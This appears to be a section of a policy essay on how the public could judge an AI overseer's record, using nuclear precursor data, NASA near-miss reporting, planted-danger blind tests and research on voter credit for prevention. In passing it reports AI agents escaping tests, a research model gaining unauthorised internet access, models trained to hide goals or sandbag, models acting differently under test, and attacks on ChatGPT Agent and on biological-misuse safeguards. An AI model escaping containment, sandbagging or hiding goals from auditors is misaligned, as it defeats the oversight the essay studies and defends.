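The near miss therefore let investigators examine a decision made on a known date, as a disaster would have, but without any deaths. The NRC also uses precursors to judge its oversight as a whole. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), plants filed 165 reports in 2024, analysts looked closely at 24, and the agency counted ten precursors, one of which came from an inspection rather than a plant's report. The ten-year total was 74, the lowest since the programme began. Because no group of precursors was becoming significantly more common, the NRC concluded that its oversight programmes "remain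 effective".

That conclusion is stronger than the figures support. With about seven events a year, only a large change would stand out from chance, and better equipment could keep the number low even under a mediocre regulator. Two of the 74 events also made up about 65 per cent of the total risk, so the count is a poor measure of the danger. But the NRC published those facts too, and it reported that failures of emergency diesel generators had caused 16 precursors in three years, equal to the highest number on record, so outsiders can use its own data to dispute its conclusion.

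An AI overseer couldn't yet do the same calculation. Engineers know roughly how often pumps fail, but when AI agents escape from a test, nobody knows whether the chance of a catastrophe was one in a thousand or one in a billion. The overseer could report something cruder, such as how many independent safeguards had failed and how many were left.

### What pilots tell NASA

Some near misses are known only to the person who made the mistake. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. The airline warned only its own pilots. Six weeks later, a TWA airliner hit the same mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

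The FAA, the aviation regulator, started a confidential reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. According to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, the FAA still pays for the scheme and normally waives the fine or suspension if a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days. This protection does not apply if the event was a crime or an accident, or if the pilot has a recent record of violations.

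According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days. They remove everything that could identify the reporter and eventually destroy the original. The public gets a searchable database of selected reports, a monthly newsletter and the report totals (106,087 in 2023). NASA cannot fix the reported problems itself, but it alerts those who can.

Developers' staff could report to a similar body, and an AI overseer's own testers could use it to report mistakes their managers would prefer to ignore. But the totals would be hard to interpret. NASA called its 2023 increase in reports a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture" (Walsh, 2023, *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'*). That increase was from 2020, when the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet. NASA had received 107,879 reports in 2019, slightly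 more than in 2023, so much of the increase probably reflected the return of air travel. Totals can also rise because flying has become more dangerous or because people are reporting more honestly, and they can fall because people have stopped reporting.

Near misses can also accumulate while an overseer does nothing. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that helicopters and airliners had come too close to each other near the airport thousands of times before, according to Claims Journal's *‘Systemic’ Flaws Led to Fatal Midair Crash Near Washington* (2026). After one near miss in 2013, a working group recommended moving or removing the helicopter route, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did neither. In *Systemic Failures Led to Midair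 Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, the NTSB blames the FAA for failing to analyse the data properly or act on it in time. To judge an overseer by near misses, people need to know what it did about each serious one and how long it took.

### Planting a danger to see if the overseer finds it

Outsiders can test the overseer without waiting for a near miss by giving it a model they have secretly made dangerous and checking whether it detects the danger. They know whether this model is dangerous, which nobody knows about a real one, so they can tell a correct intervention from a needless one.

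If an overseer catches 18 of 20 planted dangers, the best estimate of its success rate is 90 per cent, but with only 20 tests the true rate could be quite different. If the true rate were only 68 per cent, the overseer would still catch 18 or more about once in 40 attempts. If it were 99 per cent, the overseer would catch 18 or fewer about as rarely. The 95 per cent confidence interval therefore runs from about 68 to 99 per cent. With 180 catches in 200 tests, it would narrow to about 85 to 94 per cent.

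An overseer that stopped every model would catch all 20 dangerous ones, so the testers must also include harmless models. Suppose it wrongly stops 6 of 40 harmless ones, or 15 per cent. If 10 of every 1,000 real models are dangerous, an overseer with these rates would stop 9 of them, along with about 150 harmless ones. Only about one intervention in 18 would be correct. That might still be worthwhile if the nine would have killed thousands of people, and voters could debate it using measured error rates.

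Blind tests can reveal a failure that years without a disaster have hidden. Nobody had hijacked an American airliner since September 2001, but in June 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security had got fake weapons or explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. If the report was right, the screeners caught about 4 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 12 per cent, so 70 tests were enough to show that the detection rate was very low.

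The public learned the number from a leak. The government reassigned the acting head of the screening agency the same day and ordered retraining, but the department's inspector general left the results out of the public summary because they were classified. In 2017 ABC News reported that the agency had done somewhat better in a new round of tests, failing around 80 per cent of them, and the official figure again stayed secret. Officials kept such numbers secret because they might encourage terrorists. But if the secrecy had held, the agency could have gone on claiming that its screening worked.

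The NRC is more open about mock attacks on nuclear plants, where a trained team tries to get past the guards and simulate the destruction of vital equipment. According to its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, the guards performed effectively in 30 of the 33 exercises held in 2025, marginally in one and ineffectively in two. The law requires a classified and an unclassified version of the report, so the public gets the totals, while the details of each weakness go into an annex that is not public. Readers can see that the NRC rated the findings from both ineffective exercises as having very low security significance, and can ask why.

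These exercises are not blind, and they test the guards more than they test the NRC. They may also become less independent, because after 2028 the NRC plans to watch one exercise that each plant runs itself. Even so, the report shows that a government can publish how often a defence failed without telling attackers how to beat it.

Researchers have begun to run blind tests with AI. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic's researchers and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which could not examine the model's inner workings or training data, failed. With only four teams, the 95 per cent interval for the success rate runs from about 19 to 99 per cent, but the result suggests that an overseer's access matters as much as its skill. Britain's AISI and others got a worse result in *Auditing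 Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team altered some of five models so that they would hide their abilities, and another team could not reliably tell which ones. AISI deserves credit for publishing this, since the test concerned its own line of work.

A government overseer would find it hard to keep such tests blind. If it reviews ten frontier models a year, its staff will notice an eleventh that nobody has heard of. A developer could instead submit an altered version of a real model and reveal the alteration after the review. For staff who monitor AI agents, testers could mix invented records of bad behaviour with the real ones. Airports already test their screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags.

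### Flaws that AI testers found

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, have found real flaws too. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a customer's behalf. CAISI could combine them with another kind of attack to take over the agent's session about half the time and impersonate the customer on other sites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had seen the product early but did this testing on the released version, so customers had already been exposed.

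AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of ways around the company's safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic said both institutes had tested early versions of its safeguards before release, and that one of the attacks they found led it to redesign part of the system instead of fixing only the one vulnerability.

A flaw of this kind is better evidence than a model held back from release. The testers can show that an attack worked before the fix and failed afterwards, so nobody has to guess whether the danger was real. The developers' accounts also show that the institutes found flaws the companies had missed and that the companies acted on the findings. But the accounts don't show that anyone would have used the flaws to cause a catastrophe, or how many others the testers overlooked.

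Two teams working separately could estimate how many flaws they both missed. Suppose AISI finds 12 flaws in a model, CAISI finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. CAISI has found half of the flaws AISI found, so it may have found about half of all the flaws, which would put the total at about 20. The two lists contain 16 different flaws, leaving about four that neither team found. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The method underestimates the total if both teams tend to find the easy flaws. It also no longer helps the American public if CAISI keeps its findings secret, as the administration reportedly told it to do in June 2026.

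OpenAI's account of its September 2026 pause is evidence about a different overseer, the company's own safety staff. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. The company now runs frontier training without live internet access, uses its strongest models to test the barriers continually, and has a central system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

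The pause suggests that OpenAI had become more willing to stop. In July it had restarted its hacking tests after two days, shortly before the attack on Hugging Face. Eleven days without frontier training is expensive, and a company that only wanted to look careful could have found a cheaper way. But the 35 seconds are counted from when somebody gives the order. In the summer, OpenAI had been slow to recognize that an order was needed, because staff had dismissed an alert two weeks before the attack. The time from a model's first unauthorized connection to the order would be a more useful number. OpenAI could also publish how often its models get through the barriers they are testing, ideally with an outsider checking the count.

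### Where these substitutes break down

Testers can only plant dangers they have thought of. An overseer might catch 18 of 20 models that testers had trained to write computer viruses, but miss another that had learned to manipulate its users, because nobody had tested for manipulation. The interval of 68 to 99 per cent accounts for chance within the kinds of danger tested, but not for the possibility that the real danger is of another kind. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

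When people's careers depend on a figure, they have a reason to improve the figure instead of the work. An inspector general found that in 2003 and 2004, staff at San Francisco's airport tracked undercover testers and warned the screeners they were coming. An AI overseer could do something subtler, such as training its staff on last year's planted dangers. Outsiders should therefore design the tests, change them every year, and set the number of tests in advance so that nobody can stop after a lucky run.

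Even an honestly reported figure can improve because inspectors checked less. The NRC reported 48 per cent fewer security findings at nuclear sites in 2025 than in 2024. It attributed much of the fall to fewer problems in areas such as cybersecurity, but also to a change in its approach to inspection. It also carried out 10 per cent fewer inspections. Readers can allow for the drop in inspections because the NRC published it, but they cannot easily tell how much the new approach contributed.

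### Whether the overseer itself can know

A deeper problem arises if AI models come to exceed their overseer's understanding, because the overseer may then be unable to judge its own record. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of legitimate authority assume that each side can roughly follow what the other is doing. Even Joseph Raz's account, which does not require people to understand an authority's reasoning, requires them to be able to judge its record. The paper is about a superintelligent AI that governs people, which is a different but related case.

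A second paper, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), applies the idea to six existing arrangements, including AISI and the international inspection of nuclear materials. A nuclear inspector can count centrifuges and measure traces of uranium without being as clever as the engineers who built the plant, but an AI tester has nothing comparable to count. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they cannot prove that it lacks one, because a better tester might have brought it out. Disclosure helps much less when nobody understands what is disclosed than when a company is hiding something reviewers would understand.

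Rost graded the six arrangements alone and offers the resulting patterns as hypotheses. The arrangements that oversee the most capable models also tend to be new and voluntary, so their weaknesses may have little to do with the models' abilities. The point about tests doesn't depend on the grades, though.

An overseer can know some things without fully understanding a model. It can see whether an attack works, much as a mathematician can use a proof checker to confirm a proof too long to read. It can also measure how often its methods find planted dangers, even if it cannot explain why those methods work. It might use one AI model to examine another and test the examiner in the same way, but people or models would still have to think of the dangers to plant. So the overseer can know that it found a flaw and that the fix worked. When it clears a model, it can know only that the model passed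 every test its staff could devise, which is weaker evidence of safety as models become harder to understand.

### Figures an overseer could publish

Most of the figures below measure the overseer's work, but the near-miss rate measures the danger it faces. Publishing these figures would not reveal any test questions.

| Figure | What people could learn from it | How it could mislead them |
|---|---|---|
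| **Planted dangers caught, out of a number fixed in advance** | How often the overseer recognizes a danger that testers thought of | The planted dangers may be too easy |
| **Harmless models stopped in the same tests** | How much needless delay to expect | The harmless models may be too obviously harmless |
| **Serious flaws that others found after a clearance** | Some of what the overseer missed | Few outsiders may have looked, or they may have kept quiet |
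| **Near misses by severity, per million hours of AI agents' work** | Whether danger is growing faster than use | People may stop reporting |
| **Time from the first warning to action** | Whether the overseer acts on what it knows | Officials may choose a late event as the "first warning" |
| **Share of reported flaws fixed before release** | Whether its findings change anything | Developers may fix only the easy ones |

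Publishing the first row carries some risk, because a low score could encourage attackers. The overseer could delay publication for six months while it fixed the weakness, as long as it could not extend the delay. A breakdown by type of danger is more sensitive. An overseer that caught 18 of 20 planted models might have caught all 15 hacking models but only 3 of 5 biological ones, and publishing that would show attackers where to try. It could instead publish the overall score and say whether each category had met a minimum set by the legislature. A cleared reviewer could check the full breakdown and confirm that the overseer's staff had not known which models were planted.

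## Whether people credit prevention they cannot see

An overseer could publish all those figures and still get no credit from the public. Statistics can be used to work out what people should conclude about prevention they cannot see, but only elections, surveys and experiments can show whether people reach that conclusion. Most of the evidence is about floods, hurricanes and covert operations, not AI.

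### What voters reward

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending in American counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who lost their crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences. They adjusted for some counties always leaning towards one party and for some years being bad for the president's party everywhere.

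Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person over the three years before an election, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Healy and Malhotra detected no such gain from preparedness spending. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent about $3 billion on relief and $195 million on preparedness each year.

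Healy and Malhotra also estimated that spending 1 per cent more on preparedness, or about $6.7 million, reduced disaster damage over the next four years by about 0.1 per cent, or $49 million. Each dollar therefore saved about $7 in one presidential term. Counting later years too, they put the total at about $15 per dollar, after allowing for flood defences wearing out and for later savings being worth less than immediate ones. Their margin of error implies a range of roughly $3 to $27. The next dollar might also save less than the average one, because governments tend to do the most urgent projects first. Even $3 would be a good return, but voters gave presidents no reason to pursue it.

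They tested several explanations for the voters' indifference. Voters did not reward preparedness projects even when they began and ended within one president's term, so confusion over which president deserved the credit was probably not the main reason. Bigger projects won no more votes than small ones. Relief spending won votes only when the money went directly to individuals, and not when it paid to clear debris for a whole town. This is discouraging for an AI overseer, which protects everyone at once and gives no money to individuals.

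Another possible explanation is that voters cannot see how bad a disaster would have been without the preparations. Healy and Malhotra could not test this directly, and they had no data on media coverage.

### What people say they want

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, objected that election returns cannot show whether people value prevention. They asked people directly in surveys of 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. The samples matched the population on various characteristics but were not random.

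In the first survey, 69 per cent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20 per cent wanted the reverse. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also put prevention first. Support for prevention fell only modestly after people read ten arguments for relief. People still put prevention first in 2023, when the Covid-19 pandemic was less on their minds.

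The researchers then described a governor running for re-election who had either raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on disasters, or refused to. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. It increased the share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief.

People may praise prevention in a survey because it sounds responsible, so Gilens and colleagues checked for this in two ways. Before the survey mentioned prevention, they asked people to write down their thoughts about disaster spending. Thirty per cent brought up prevention, nearly as many as the 33 per cent who brought up relief. They also found that voters had approved 82 per cent of the 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness that legislatures had put to them since 1990, compared with 75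 per cent of all referendums put to them by legislatures. Eleven votes are too few to show that prevention is unusually popular, but they show that people will pay for it when they see it described on the ballot.

Bechtel and Mannino (2021) got a similar result in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, which asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48 per cent to preparedness, according to Gilens and colleagues. The federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010. Living through a disaster did not systematically increase people's support for preparedness, but information about a project's cost and effectiveness did change their support for that project.

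### How both findings can be true

Voters may like prevention but not know who provided it. Gilens and colleagues told people exactly what the governor had done, but a voter in a real election may never hear that a flood defence exists. Relief is easier to notice because it follows a disaster that is already in the news.

Suppose a new flood defence would win over 10% of the voters who heard about it, but only 1% of voters hear about it. The president's party would then gain just 0.1 percentage points. Healy and Malhotra's results are consistent with an effect that small. For a rise in preparedness spending from $1 to $10 per person, their estimates range from a loss of about 0.6 points to a gain of about 0.1.

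Lack of information is therefore a plausible explanation, though nobody has shown that it is the only one. Healy and Malhotra find some further support for it in Project Impact, a well-publicized federal programme of the late 1990s that gave 57 communities grants for disaster preparation and involved local businesses and leaders. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did about 1.9 points better in the participating counties than elsewhere. This is only suggestive, because those counties may have differed in other ways.

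Interest in prevention can also fade quickly. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and other flood defences as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent named hurricane protection as their top concern. People could choose two priorities in the first survey and only one in the second, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large fall.

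An AI overseer could apparently earn some credit by telling people what it does. But Gilens and colleagues never told anyone whether the governor's spending had prevented any damage, so people were giving credit for effort, which a useless overseer can advertise as easily as a good one. Similarly, Healy and Malhotra suggest that airport screening gets so much money because it is visible to passengers, although they could not tell how badly the screeners did in undercover tests.

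### Why secrets sound convincing

Secrecy could even help an overseer's reputation. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) describes three experiments on American foreign policy. In the first, people recommending which foreign politicians to support gave more weight to secret information than to public information. In the second, people rated government documents more highly when the documents were supposedly secret. In the third, people thought better of others' decisions when those decisions relied on secret information.

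The researchers summarized their work in The New York Times after the NSA's mass collection of phone records became public, warning that people "tend to inflate the value of 'secret' information simply because it is secret." This can be reasonable, since governments often classify information because it was hard to get or because an enemy would want it, so a secret document may on average be better than a public one. But the agency asking for trust also decides what to call secret.

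If the same thing happens with AI, a decision to hold back a model would look wiser when officials said it rested on classified tests than when they published the tests. This would help a good overseer get its decisions accepted, but it would help a bad one just as much and give both a reason to classify more than necessary. General Alexander's claim about 54 terrorist events probably seemed more credible because the evidence was secret, until people with clearances examined the cases.

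Partial disclosure may have a similar effect. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) uses two survey experiments to argue that comments from unnamed officials can raise support for military action because people infer that the policy is succeeding. An official who anonymously told a reporter that the government had quietly stopped a dangerous AI model might gain support for the overseer without giving anyone a claim they could check.

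In an experiment on international talks, *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* found that people generally disliked secrecy but accepted it more readily when it protected sensitive information or made an agreement more likely. They were less willing to accept it when the government wanted to avoid criticism at home. This is close to David Luban's view that a secret is suspect if officials keep it to escape fair objections. But people can apply that distinction only if they know the real reason for the secrecy, and a government trying to avoid criticism is unlikely to admit it.

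### Whether good results excuse the rest

Scharpf denied that good results could fully make up for giving people no say. Ordinary people may be more willing to accept having no say when the results are good, at least if they know what those results are.

Myrick, in *Why So Secretive?* (2020), ran three experiments in November 2018, each with about 1,000 American adults. Participants read about an American operation abroad, such as helping rebels against a dictator. Some read that the government had informed the public, and others that it had kept the operation completely secret. Participants rated the government's actions from 1 to 7, then rated them again after learning whether the operation had succeeded.

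| Experiment | Effect of secrecy before people knew the result | Effect of secrecy afterwards | Effect of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary secrecy** | −0.59 | −0.18 | +1.20 |
| **Ordinary secrecy, with some people also told that the public opposed the operation** | −0.58 | −0.27 | +1.21 |
| **Secrecy that military experts said would not affect the outcome** | −0.89 | −0.50 | +1.19 |

Success mattered between 2.5 and 6.5 times as much as secrecy, and far more than public consent. In the second experiment, some participants read that more than 80 per cent of the public opposed the operation. This lowered their approval by 0.31 points at first, but by 0.18 points once they knew the result. Myrick concludes that Americans have a weak preference for openness in foreign policy.

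Peter Esaiasson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about public decisions more generally in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019). In many experiments, some with invented cases and some in real settings, they found that people's acceptance of a decision depended much more on whether it was the one they wanted than on whether the procedure was fair. But a decision can suit one person without being good for everyone else. A developer, for example, might accept a careless clearance of its own model.

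These experiments suggest that people will forgive a great deal in exchange for success, but the participants always learned the result, and an AI overseer's public usually does not. That public is closer to the first column of Myrick's table, where people know about the secrecy and have no success to weigh against it. They may also think the secrecy is unnecessary, as the groups seeking the White House framework do, and the third experiment suggests that this makes people less forgiving.

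The two lines of research on secrecy are compatible because Travers and colleagues asked people to judge information, while Myrick asked them to judge a government's conduct. Someone could believe a secret report because it is secret and still resent the officials who kept it from her. People might therefore believe an overseer's warnings about a model but dislike the way the overseer makes decisions.

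### Who Americans trust with AI

Surveys about AI suggest that Americans want prevention but have doubts about the people who would provide it. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80 per cent said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Because the question mentioned this tradeoff, it tests support better than asking only whether safety is good.

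In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 62 per cent of people had little or no confidence in the government to regulate the use of AI effectively. Pew also found that 59 per cent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Handing oversight to a company's own safety board would therefore not obviously solve the government's problem with public trust.

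In spring 2025, Pew asked a different question, whether people trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Forty-four per cent did and 47 per cent did not. Because the wording changed, we cannot tell from the two surveys whether trust rose. The 2025 answers also differed by party. A few months after a Republican president took office, 54 per cent of Republicans trusted the country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats. Few people in either party can have known much about how well the government tested AI models, so many were probably judging the president.

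These surveys all predate the executive order of June 2026, the suspension of Anthropic's models and the dispute over the unpublished framework. They show the mood Americans were in when they first heard about confidential oversight, but not what they think of it now. Their questions were also about regulation in general, and a person could distrust the government to regulate AI while trusting a particular group of testers.

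### When public trust is evidence

A poll is evidence of an overseer's quality only if people would have answered differently about a worse one. Trust that comes from party loyalty or from the word "classified" isn't such evidence, because it would be just as high if the overseer's tests were worthless. Likewise, if most Democrats distrust an overseer because of who is president, their distrust isn't evidence that its staff are missing dangerous models.

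An overseer that nobody trusts may get less cooperation from developers and less money from Congress, which may make it worse at preventing harm. Low perceived legitimacy can therefore damage output legitimacy, even when people distrust the overseer for bad reasons.

Opinion also bears more directly on input legitimacy, because people are the best authority on what they want. If most citizens, after hearing the arguments, would accept a month's delay to remove a small risk of a mass disaster, officials have good reason to consider that. Asking them would also help with Steffek's worry that experts will assume they know what the public wants. But answering a survey gives people no power over the decision, so a poll in which 70 per cent say they would approve of secrecy does not meet Thompson's condition of actual approval.

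Researchers could test whether people's trust in an AI overseer can depend on how well it works. They could tell one group that an overseer had caught 18 of 20 planted dangers, tell a second that it had caught 8, and tell a third only that the results were classified. If the first group trusted the overseer much more than the second, publishing such figures would bring public trust closer to the overseer's actual performance. If the third group trusted it as much as the first, officials with poor results would have a strong reason to keep them secret.
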